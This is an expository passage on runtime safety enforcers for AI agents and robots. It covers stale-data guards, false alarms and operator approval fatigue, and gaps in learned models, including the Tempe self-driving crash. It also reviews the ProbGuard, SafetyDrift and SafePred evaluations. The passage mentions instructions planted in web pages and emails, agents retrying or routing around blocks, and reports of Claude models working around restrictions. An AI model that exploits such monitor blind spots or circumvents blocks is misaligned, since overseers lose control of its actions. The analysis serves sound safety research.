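AI agents can meet a similar problem when they share data with other programs. An agent reads a record, spends some time planning, and then tries to change something on the basis of what it read. If another program has altered the data in the meantime, the change may no longer be safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied three kinds of guard that check for this at the moment of the write:

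- A global-epoch guard blocks if anything in the system has changed.
- A version guard blocks if the record that the agent read has changed.
- A predicate guard checks again whether the conditions for a safe action hold.

None of these guards predicts anything, but the epoch and version guards use a coarse abstraction that puts harmless and harmful changes in the same category.

The study covers sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot of data that has passed validation. An update to the audit record and a failed validation would both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation would make the promotion unsafe. Zheng and colleagues count a change as invalidating if it breaks the operation's precondition, withdraws permission,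 damages the data's integrity, or means the intended effect is already in place. They replayed identical proposals under every guard, so differences in the agents' behaviour could not affect the comparison.

On 1,600 harmless changes in a PostgreSQL database, the epoch guard blocked 100%, the version guard 80% and the predicate guard none. All three stopped every harmful change that the predicate guard's conditions covered. The 80% follows directly from the test's design, because 1,280 of the changes altered the record that the agent had read, and the version guard blocked all of these. The other 320 altered only monitoring data, and it blocked none of them. In a separate test with sixteen programs writing at random times, the version guard's spurious blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the harmless share of writes rose from 10% to 70%. The number of spurious blocks in practice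 thus depends mostly on how busy the shared data is.

The predicate guard's precision means that it can miss hazards its conditions do not cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five such hazards, including an approval that expired after the agent read it, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them because they changed the record. It missed the other two, an exhausted quota and a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete, because those changes were in other tables. A coarse guard can catch some hazards that nobody listed, which is one reason to keep it despite the spurious blocks.

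In the same study, agents repeated the blocked action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and shown the current value. All these blocks were justified, so the result may not carry over to spurious ones. A predictive enforcer can report the continuation that triggered its block, but an agent that would never have produced that continuation has nothing useful to correct, so it seems more likely to get stuck in a loop.

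Zheng and colleagues compare their results with a 29.3% rate of alarms by formal monitors on harmless runs. That figure comes from a narrow test by Kekatos and colleagues, who replayed recordings from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for AI agents. They used five rules, each requiring an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules raised an alarm on 36 of 123 harmless runs by the model GPT-4o, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. Because no agent was running and the monitor blocked nothing, the test doesn't show how many tasks would have failed.

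The recordings also contain no approvals, because in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start. The rules therefore raised an alarm at every action of a risky type, and the 29.3% mainly measures how often ordinary tasks include such actions. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which users talk with the agent throughout, 52.5% of recorded runs contain the user's permission before a change, so the same rules would have had approvals to check. Kekatos and colleagues consider the 29.3% rate too high for blocking and suggest using the alarms to select runs for human review.

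### What false alarms do to operators

Human review also has limits, because real dangers are usually rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and an enforcer flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 1,998. Only about one alarm in 23 is real, so a reviewer who approves every flagged action is right more than 95% of the time.

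Claude Code offers some evidence of how people respond to frequent prompts. Without auto mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users disable all the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of prompts. Most of these were probably for harmless commands, so the percentage alone does not show carelessness.

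A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software site that summarised Anthropic's data, reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support a change to its own product, and tiredness could explain part of the decline. The prompts also come from fixed rules, not predictions. But like those prompts, a spurious block that asks for approval makes the user check yet another harmless action.

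Some spurious blocks are still worth accepting. Let q be the probability that an action leads to harm, H the loss from that harm, and C the loss from a spurious block. Blocking is better on average when qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (C + H). If a spurious block wastes one minute and a deletion destroys 40 hours of work, the threshold is 1 in 2,401, so the enforcer breaks even if it makes 2,400 spurious blocks for every deletion it prevents. If the user can undo the deletion in a minute, the threshold rises to one half.

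*Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where caution caused little delay. The robot keeps an extra distance from others that depends on how wrong its recent predictions have been. In 300 simulated runs with a moving obstacle, this reduced the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0% to 1.33% and made the average run 0.68 seconds longer. Totaled over all runs, the added travel time was about eight seconds for each run in which the extra distance prevented contact.

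The break-even calculation assumes that a block causes only delay and that the enforcer stays switched on. The first assumption fails when a block causes a detour into a wall. The second fails when a user disables all prompts after too many false alarms, which also removes the protection against deletions. This is a reason to apply the all-futures rule mainly to actions that nobody can undo, and to accept more risk elsewhere.

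## Missed violations when the model leaves futures out

If the model leaves out a bad future, the all-futures test gives the same result as it would for a safe action, so the enforcer releases the action and nothing looks wrong at the time. People usually do notice a spurious block, because an action that should have worked fails.

### How an omission becomes a violation

Suppose the database agent quits immediately after a failed write in 1% of runs, but the model includes only runs that close the connection. As in the earlier example, the enforcer releases both the open and the later quit, so about ten in 1,000 runs end with an open connection. Holding back every open would have prevented these violations, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing any useful work.

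Leaving a bad future out of the model can cause a missed violation only if the model contains no other bad future after the same prefix. If the model also contained a run in which the session times out before the close, the enforcer would still hold back the open, and the missing quit would make no difference. Crude models often have this redundancy by accident. Designers who refine a model to reduce spurious blocks remove bad futures that cannot happen, so the enforcer depends more on the model including every bad future that is actually possible.

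### Behaviour missing from the logs

A model learned from logs can lack a behaviour because that behaviour did not occur during recording. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who records 30 runs therefore has a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

The same formula gives an upper limit for the rate of a behaviour that has not appeared. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%:

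p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 runs, this gives 9.5%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 30 clean runs are not enough to show that.

| Runs without the behaviour | Upper limit for its rate | Expected cases in 10,000 further runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

The limit is roughly 3/n, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

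The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. If the 30 runs came in three batches of ten and every run in a batch turned out the same way, the logs contain only three independent observations and the limit rises to 63%. An attacker who plants payment requests in emails doesn't act at a fixed rate, so a long period without attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Smoothing, which gives unseen transitions a small probability, helps only with transitions between states the model already has.

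### Gaps that more data may not fill

Designers also leave out some conditions on purpose. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, gives the example of sensor and actuator failures, which are rare but can be catastrophic. It calls leaving them out "overly optimistic", but a model in which sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The overview's compromise is to give failures a probability and keep the total risk low.

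A limit on how far the enforcer looks ahead also excludes futures. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varied this limit in five simulated environments. In one of them, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In another environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In the other three environments, the lookahead had little effect on safety.

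A model can also start out correct and become wrong later. Suppose an administrator gives the database agent a fifth call, "restart", which ends the session without closing the connection. The old model contains no run with a restart, so the enforcer still releases every open. An enforcer could detect a new tool at its first call by the unfamiliar name, but changed permissions are harder to notice. If the agent loses the right to close connections, it may make the same calls as before, and only the database's responses will differ. An update to the agent's language model can change what the agent does after a failed write even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

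*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield that estimates hidden changes in the environment while the agent is running. In simulated tasks outside the training conditions, it consistently led to fewer violations than other methods. However, the shield must first learn from an existing dataset, so it probably works best when changes resemble the variation in that data.

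Another cause is a variable that the designer drops to make the model smaller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how designers can disregard features that are irrelevant to safety, such as temperature and destination for a delivery drone. The effect depends on what replaces the dropped variable. A model that keeps every outcome possible at any temperature includes extra futures, like the banking model that could not distinguish a legitimate transfer from an attack. But cold weather reduces a battery's capacity, so a model that assumes a typical, mild temperature leaves out flights in which the drone loses power over a street.

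### Learning the model during use

Most shielding methods assume that the designer already knows the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment, which *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a strong assumption. In 2022, two research groups tried to avoid this assumption by learning a model of the environment while the agent was training.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) stored the agent's past runs in a tree and merged states whose recorded futures did not contradict each other. Merging lets the shield generalise, so if an action caused a crash in one state, the shield also blocks it in the states merged with that one. When there is little data, almost any two states look compatible, so the method merges two states only if they share a long enough recorded continuation.

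Waga and colleagues treated actions that the agent had never tried as leading to an extra state that counts as safe, much like the paradise state in earlier shields. Their shield therefore allows an untried action unless the model already contains evidence against it. The usual shield construction would block all untried actions, which would stop the agent from learning.

Waga and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated environments, including a water tank, a taxi, a car race and a grid shared by two robots, and trained 30 controllers per method in each. On average, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven. In the car race, the number fell by about 77%, from 180 to roughly 41. In the two-robot grid, it fell by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controllers avoided undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes, compared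 with 80% for controllers trained without a shield. The researchers think the shield probably also blocked useful exploration, which would mean the learned model caused spurious blocks as well as missed violations.

An earlier, more cautious method performed worse than the new shield during training. It counted a state as safe only if every action from that state was safe, so it often permitted no actions. In those cases, the agent explored as if it had no shield. In the two-robot grid, this method led to 7,322 episodes with undesired behaviour, more than training without protection did.

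Waga and colleagues prove that their shield prevents all violations if the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The shield can delay learning such a model, because the outcomes of the actions it blocks never appear in the logs. The method also assumes that the environment is deterministic once both sides have chosen their actions.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, dropped that last assumption. Their agents had to cross 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles, in three layouts of eight sizes each. After every 1,000 episodes, they learned a new probabilistic model from all the runs so far and computed a new shield from it. During training, the shield treated an action with unknown effects as harmless. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, they propose assuming instead that such an action causes a violation.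 This blocks anything the agent has not explored enough, but also causes more spurious blocks.

In two of the layouts, the shield made hardly any difference on the three smallest grids but generally reduced violations on the larger ones. In the third layout, it had almost no effect at any size, perhaps because the pits were farther from the best paths. On one medium-sized grid, agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while agents without one needed about twice as many. Early in training, both kinds of agent consistently fell into pits. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can learn to prevent them. This matters little in a simulation, but it is a serious objection if the violation is a deleted database or a collision. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an exception,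 in which an agent that already has a safe way to explore could collect the necessary data without violations.

Later work has produced better results under stronger assumptions. Brorholt and colleagues also update the shield during training, and in most of their environments it allowed about as many violations as a shield computed from the true model. In the gravity environment, about 4% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 99.2% without a shield. However, they assume that the designer knows every possible transition and lacks only the probabilities, so their method can't discover a future that the designer left out, though it can learn that a known one is more likely than it seemed. Learning also involves some danger, because in 5% of steps the agent ignores the shield and picks a random action. When they removed this exception, the agent eventually stopped trying new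 actions once the shield had found a permitted route, and in two environments it missed better ones.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, where there was no crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the system's predictions in detail.

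The vehicle's planner played a similar role to the crowd robot's. It changed course or braked if it predicted that an object would cross its path. The predictions depended on the object's class, which determined a typical goal, and on its earlier positions. The pedestrian's real path was missing from these predictions for two reasons:

- ATG had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the possible goals of pedestrians. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one.
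- Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It also treated objects of unknown type as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
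| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The system tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds, but for the first four seconds it did not predict that she would be in the vehicle's path. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible.

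More driving alone would not have fixed this model. ATG's vehicles had already covered the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests, and ATG trained them to handle this. The company knew that pedestrians jaywalked, but its software did not include jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal.

When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. ATG had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The vehicle travelled about 19 metres during that second. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because ATG had designed it not to brake at full force just to make a crash less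 severe. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It would probably have hit her even without the delay, since avoiding her at 1.2 seconds would already have required harder braking than ATG's limits allowed. But together, the delay and the rule against full braking to soften a crash removed a chance to reduce the impact speed.

The NTSB did not name the prediction error as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone was distracting her. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed several contributing factors:

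- ATG's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against their growing complacency
- the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The findings describe the prediction error as a limitation whose risk ATG should have managed better. One available safeguard was Volvo's emergency braking, which ATG had disabled during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

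After the crash, ATG added jaywalking as a possible goal, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the braking delay. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. This is good evidence that the changes address the omissions that caused this failure, but little evidence about omissions that no crash has yet revealed. ATG also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

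## Errors in probabilities learned from past runs

A model can contain every real future and still mislead an enforcer if it gives those futures the wrong probabilities. This matters for enforcers that intervene when the predicted probability that the run stays safe, P_safe, falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 1, such an enforcer intervenes whenever the model gives a violation any chance at all, which is almost the all-futures rule. With θ just above zero, it intervenes only when the model predicts that a violation is nearly certain, which is close to the no-good-future rule. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how likely the bad futures are, which developers often estimate from records of past runs.

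### From recorded runs to an alarm

ProbGuard, the system that estimated how often a household agent turns on the stove, works this way. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues published it in 2025 under the name Pro²Guard and revised it in 2026. For a policy against unattended stoves, the steps are:

1. State the policy: the agent must never be out of the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on.
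2. List the yes-or-no facts, or predicates, in the policy: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and time T has passed. Their combinations are the abstract states, at most eight here.
3. Count the transitions between these states in runs recorded before deployment, and smooth the counts. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.
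4. At runtime, find the current abstract state and compute P_safe, the probability that the chain never reaches the forbidden state from there.
5. If P_safe is below θ, intervene.

Suppose the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9. ProbGuard can halt the run, or it can add an alert to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition, so that the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves. The alert is only advice, because the agent still chooses its next action.

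The smoothing formula for the transition from state i to state j is

(n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i α).

Here n_ij is the number of times j followed i in the records, n_i is the number of recorded transitions out of i, and k_i is the number of successors that the designer considers possible. ProbGuard uses α = 1. If a state has four possible successors and 184 recorded transitions, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or 0.5%. With only three recorded transitions, it gets 1/7, or 14%. Smoothing therefore makes the enforcer cautious about states with little data, but the 14% comes almost entirely from the formula and is weak evidence about the agent. A transition that the designer has wrongly ruled out keeps a probability of zero.

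### How a small error grows

Like spurious blocks, hazards add up over a task: at a constant hazard h per step, the chance of staying safe for n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. Suppose the real hazard is 0.3% per step and the model's estimate is 0.1%. Over a few steps this hardly matters, but the gap widens as the task gets longer:

| Steps left | Real chance of staying safe | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
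| 10 | 97% | 99% |
| 50 | 86% | 95% |
| 200 | 55% | 82% |
| 500 | 22% | 61% |

With θ = 0.7 and an exact model, the enforcer would intervene at the start of any task of 119 steps or more. With the wrong model, it intervenes at the start only if the task has at least 357 steps, so it never acts in a 200-step task, although 45% of runs end in a violation. If the two hazards are swapped, the enforcer intervenes at the start of every 200-step task, even though 82% of them would have stayed safe.

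An error of this size is easy to make. At a hazard of 0.3%, a record of 1,000 steps contains three violations on average, but it has a 20% chance of containing one or none, which would lead a developer to estimate the hazard at 0.1% or less.

Errors grow even faster when a system stays in the same abstract state for a long time. Suppose that at each step a car has a 99.98% chance of remaining in its current state, a 0.01% chance of stopping safely, and a 0.01% chance of colliding. The chance that it eventually collides is 50%. A model that assigns 0.019% to stopping and 0.001% to colliding is wrong by less than 0.01 percentage points on each transition, but it puts the chance of an eventual collision at only 5%. That chance depends on the ratio of the two small probabilities, which small absolute errors can change greatly.

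Smoothing can cause the opposite error in such a system. If a state has 10,000 recorded transitions and none led to a collision, smoothing with α = 1 still gives a collision a probability of about 0.01% per step. At ten steps per second, this adds up to 9.5% over 100 seconds of driving. The driving chains in ProbGuard have this structure, staying in the same state with a probability above 99.9%. Wang and colleagues used plain counts for them instead of smoothing.

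### Driving: warning time against false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in simulation on Apollo, a driving system. They chose seven scenarios that lead to a traffic violation or a collision, and learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They then measured how long before the violation P_safe first fell below θ, and how often it also fell below θ in runs that stayed safe.

| Scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | Warning at θ = 0.5 | Warning at θ = 0.7 |
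|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, first case | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Red light, second case | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light, third case | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, first case | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second case | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

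ProbGuard warned before every violation at all three thresholds. At θ = 0.7 this means little, because it also raised an alarm in every safe run. The results at θ = 0.3 are more informative because there were no false alarms. Four of the seven warnings at that threshold came at least six seconds before the violation. The other three came less than a second before, and the shortest lead time was a tenth of one control cycle, too short for the car to respond.

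Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in false alarms mainly to the strictness of a high threshold, and partly to estimation error in the learned model. One of their examples, a difficult left turn, shows the effect of the threshold. The model estimates a slow car's collision risk at 47.15% when nobody with priority is ahead and 56.78% when another vehicle with priority is there, so P_safe is about 53% in the first situation and 43% in the second. With θ = 0.5 the enforcer intervenes only in the second situation, with 0.7 in both, and with 0.3 in neither. Only thresholds between about 0.43 and 0.53 separate the two situations, so an estimation error of about ten percentage points could eliminate the distinction.

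The threshold probably explains only part of this. An alarm at θ = 0.7 means that the model's estimated risk of a violation exceeded 30% at some moment, and this happened in every safe run, across situations as different as lane changes and stationary obstacles. Some of those runs may have been that dangerous and ended safely by luck. But the developers had recorded the training runs in scenarios chosen because they produced violations, which may have led the model to overestimate the risk of ordinary driving.

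### Household tasks: safety against completion

The household tests used a simulated home and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old language model. Again there were 30 recorded runs for each task. The last column of this table divides the fall in completed runs by the fall in unsafe runs:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completions lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
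| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Halt at θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| Halt at θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Halt at θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| Halt at θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Re-prompt at θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

Halting at 0.9 almost eliminated unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs then ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. An enforcer with no model, which halts runs at random before they begin, would lose 59.38 completions for every 40.63 unsafe runs it prevented, a ratio of 1.46. ProbGuard's ratio at 0.9, its strictest setting, was only slightly better. The last step up, from 0.7 to 0.9, had an especially poor ratio, with almost four completions lost for each additional unsafe run prevented.

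Re-prompting had by far the best ratio. Its predictions were no better than those of the strictest halting mode, since it used the same model and threshold. But a false alarm was less disruptive, because an agent that was doing nothing dangerous could read the alert and carry on. Whether one unsafe run in seven is acceptable depends on the harm, and it is a lot if the result is a kitchen fire.

### How many runs are enough

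ProbGuard includes a rule for when to stop recording runs. The target is a model whose predicted probability of staying safe is, with 95% confidence, within 0.1 of the true value. Reaching it takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and between 185 and 1,016 for driving. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs in their experiments to test whether the enforcer is useful with realistic amounts of data, and they do not present the learned models as certified.

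If 21 of 30 complete runs stay safe, the estimated probability of staying safe is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 83%. That interval includes both values from the 200-step example, 55% and 82%, so 30 runs may not be enough to distinguish a task that usually stays safe from one that goes wrong almost half the time.

The driving requirement is lower partly because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee covers only the one property that the enforcer checks, and it relies on plain counts. Smoothing would extend the guarantee to many properties at once, but the required number of runs would then depend on how strongly the chain magnifies small errors. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor at 1 to 481 for the household chains and 10 million to 100 million for the driving chains, which makes the stronger guarantee impractical for driving.

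Even a model that meets the accuracy target can lead the enforcer to the wrong decision near the threshold. If the real chance of staying safe is 62% and the model predicts 71%, the prediction is within the permitted error, but an enforcer with θ = 0.7 would not act. A designer can allow for this by raising θ or by using a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate, though either change leads to more spurious blocks.

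### Errors that more data cannot fix

The guarantee assumes that the real agent moves between the chosen abstract states with fixed probabilities. If it does not, more data will make the estimates more precise without correcting the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction, and that delayed effects or dependence on history can bias the risk estimates.

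Suppose that one in ten of the database agent's writes fails. The agent always closes the connection after a successful write and always quits after a failed one. The policy mentions only open connections and quitting, so a method that takes its predicates from the policy produces an abstract state "connection open" that does not record whether the write worked. With enough runs, the model will correctly learn that 10% of open connections end in a violation. But after the write, the risk is either zero or 100%. An enforcer with θ = 0.8 never intervenes, even after a failed write, while one with θ = 0.95 intervenes on every connection. Adding the predicate "the last write failed" would solve the problem, but the designer has to know that it matters.

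*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives a real example of such averaging. The study recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and sorted each moment into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The level depended on how sensitive the data was that the agent had read, how powerful its tools were, and whether its actions could be undone. In a single chain for all tasks, an agent had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level, but 29.5% from the critical level. This order is the wrong way round because the chain mixes different kinds of task, and mild states occurred disproportionately in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. In separate chains for each kind of task, higher levels were riskier. The risk from a mild state was 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in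 system administration and debugging, so the pooled figure was far off for all three.

The same chain also predicts that every agent will eventually violate the policy, because it has no state for a finished task. In the debugging tasks, however, 97% of runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori avoid this problem by predicting only a few steps ahead.

A statistical test clearly rejected the Markov assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Using the last two levels raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, and using three raised it to 83.6%. Yet a monitor that used two levels and one that used only the current level both detected 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A failed Markov assumption does not change an enforcer's decisions if the errors leave P_safe on the same side of θ.

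This test could hardly have revealed a difference, however, because the kind of task predicted violations so strongly that the quality of the chain barely mattered. Going by the violation counts for each kind of task, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The monitor caught 95%, with the same false alarm rate. The labels add some doubt too, because they depend mostly on which tools the agent used and not on what it sent, so an email with properly anonymised data could still count as a leak.

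Developers can at least check the Markov assumption before they rely on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a procedure for this. It fits one chain in which the next state depends on the current state and another in which it depends on the last two, and then computes

Δ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of each chain, a measure of how well it fits the records, and k is its number of free parameters. If Δ is positive, the better fit of the larger chain does not justify its extra parameters, and the simple chain is preferable. A further test compares how quickly runs succeed in the chain and in the records. This can reveal that the agent's behaviour changes during a run. If either test fails, the developer should divide the records into more uniform groups before counting transitions.

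The chains passed tests on the held-out halves of seven sets of controlled runs, and their predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the observed rates. That is good accuracy for a success rate, but an error that large would exceed the total risk permitted when θ = 0.95, which is five points. The tests also use the abstract states, so they may not reveal that the abstraction has dropped an important fact, such as the outcome of a write.

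### When the agent reacts to a block

A chain learned before deployment describes how the agent behaves without intervention. Once the enforcer starts intervening, the agent receives messages that do not appear in any recorded run, and its behaviour may change in response. This is a general problem in machine learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains that interventions change the joint distribution of the variables, so the classical guarantees of statistical learning no longer apply.

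Suppose 98% of recorded database sessions with an open connection end with a close. The enforcer now blocks a write to a protected table. The agent might close the connection and report the problem, try the write again, or look for another way to change the table. The abstract state is still "connection open", so P_safe is still 98%, even though it comes entirely from sessions without a block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its Claude models worked around restrictions.

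An agent's reaction to an alert can also reduce the risk. Re-prompting worked in the household tests only because the agent often changed its plan after an alert. Halting at θ = 0.9 left 2.60% of runs unsafe, presumably because the alarm came too late or not at all. Re-prompting at the same threshold left 14.07% unsafe, so in about 11 of every 100 runs the agent probably received an alert and still ended up in the unsafe state. The learned chain could not have predicted this share, because no recorded run contained an alert.

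Replacing the model with one learned from runs with the enforcer switched on can underestimate the danger if the enforcer halts runs and the developer counts those runs as safe. Under halting at 0.9, only 2.60% of household runs reached an unsafe state, so the agent would appear to have become much less dangerous. The new model would then trigger fewer halts, and the violations would return.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* handles runs that end early by counting their transitions up to that point and recording no outcome. According to the paper, this should cause only a small distortion, because fewer than 10% of the runs in its case study ended early. Halting at θ = 0.9, however, cut short about 87% of household runs, and the enforcer selected those runs because they looked dangerous.

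Re-prompting avoids most of this difficulty, because the runs continue and their outcomes can still be observed. A developer could also add "the enforcer has just intervened" as a predicate, so that the chain learns separate probabilities for what the agent does next. These probabilities would hold only for the current settings, because with a different θ the enforcer would intervene at other moments. The developer would then have to record new runs.

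## Language models used to predict the consequences of actions

A developer has to record an agent's runs before building a Markov chain of its behaviour. A language model doesn't need these records because its training text already contains a great deal about how software, websites and kitchens behave, so it can make predictions even about actions that nobody has recorded or listed.

### How SafePred checks an action

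SafePred, the guardrail Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls a language model before each action. The model receives the user's task, the agent's current plan, the current screen, the proposed action, the safety rules and up to seven recent steps.

The check then has four steps:

1. The model makes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening.
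2. It makes a long-term prediction: whether the action brings the task closer to completion, creates obstacles, or does something irreversible. It does not simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable, because the environment can change and an attacker can intervene at any stage.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score.
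4. If the score is above 0.7, SafePred blocks the action. The agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one example, an agent has written a shell script and is about to run it with administrator rights. The model predicts that the system will ask for a password and that the agent will type the word "password". SafePred blocks the action, and on its next attempt the agent waits for the user to enter the real password.

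One of SafePred's rules forbids actions that are irrelevant to the task or counterproductive. In another example, an agent keeps clicking a bookmark button that has already failed to help, and SafePred blocks the click because it would achieve nothing. Blocks like this prevent wasted effort rather than harm, so SafePred partly serves to guide the agent through its task, which probably explains some of its effect on task completion.

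### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the benchmark OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP, in which attackers plant instructions in web pages. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, while SafePred's predictor and HarmonyGuard both ran on Qwen3-Max. A run counted as compliant if a language model acting as judge found no broken rule.

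| Guardrail | OS-Harm: compliant | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: compliant | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

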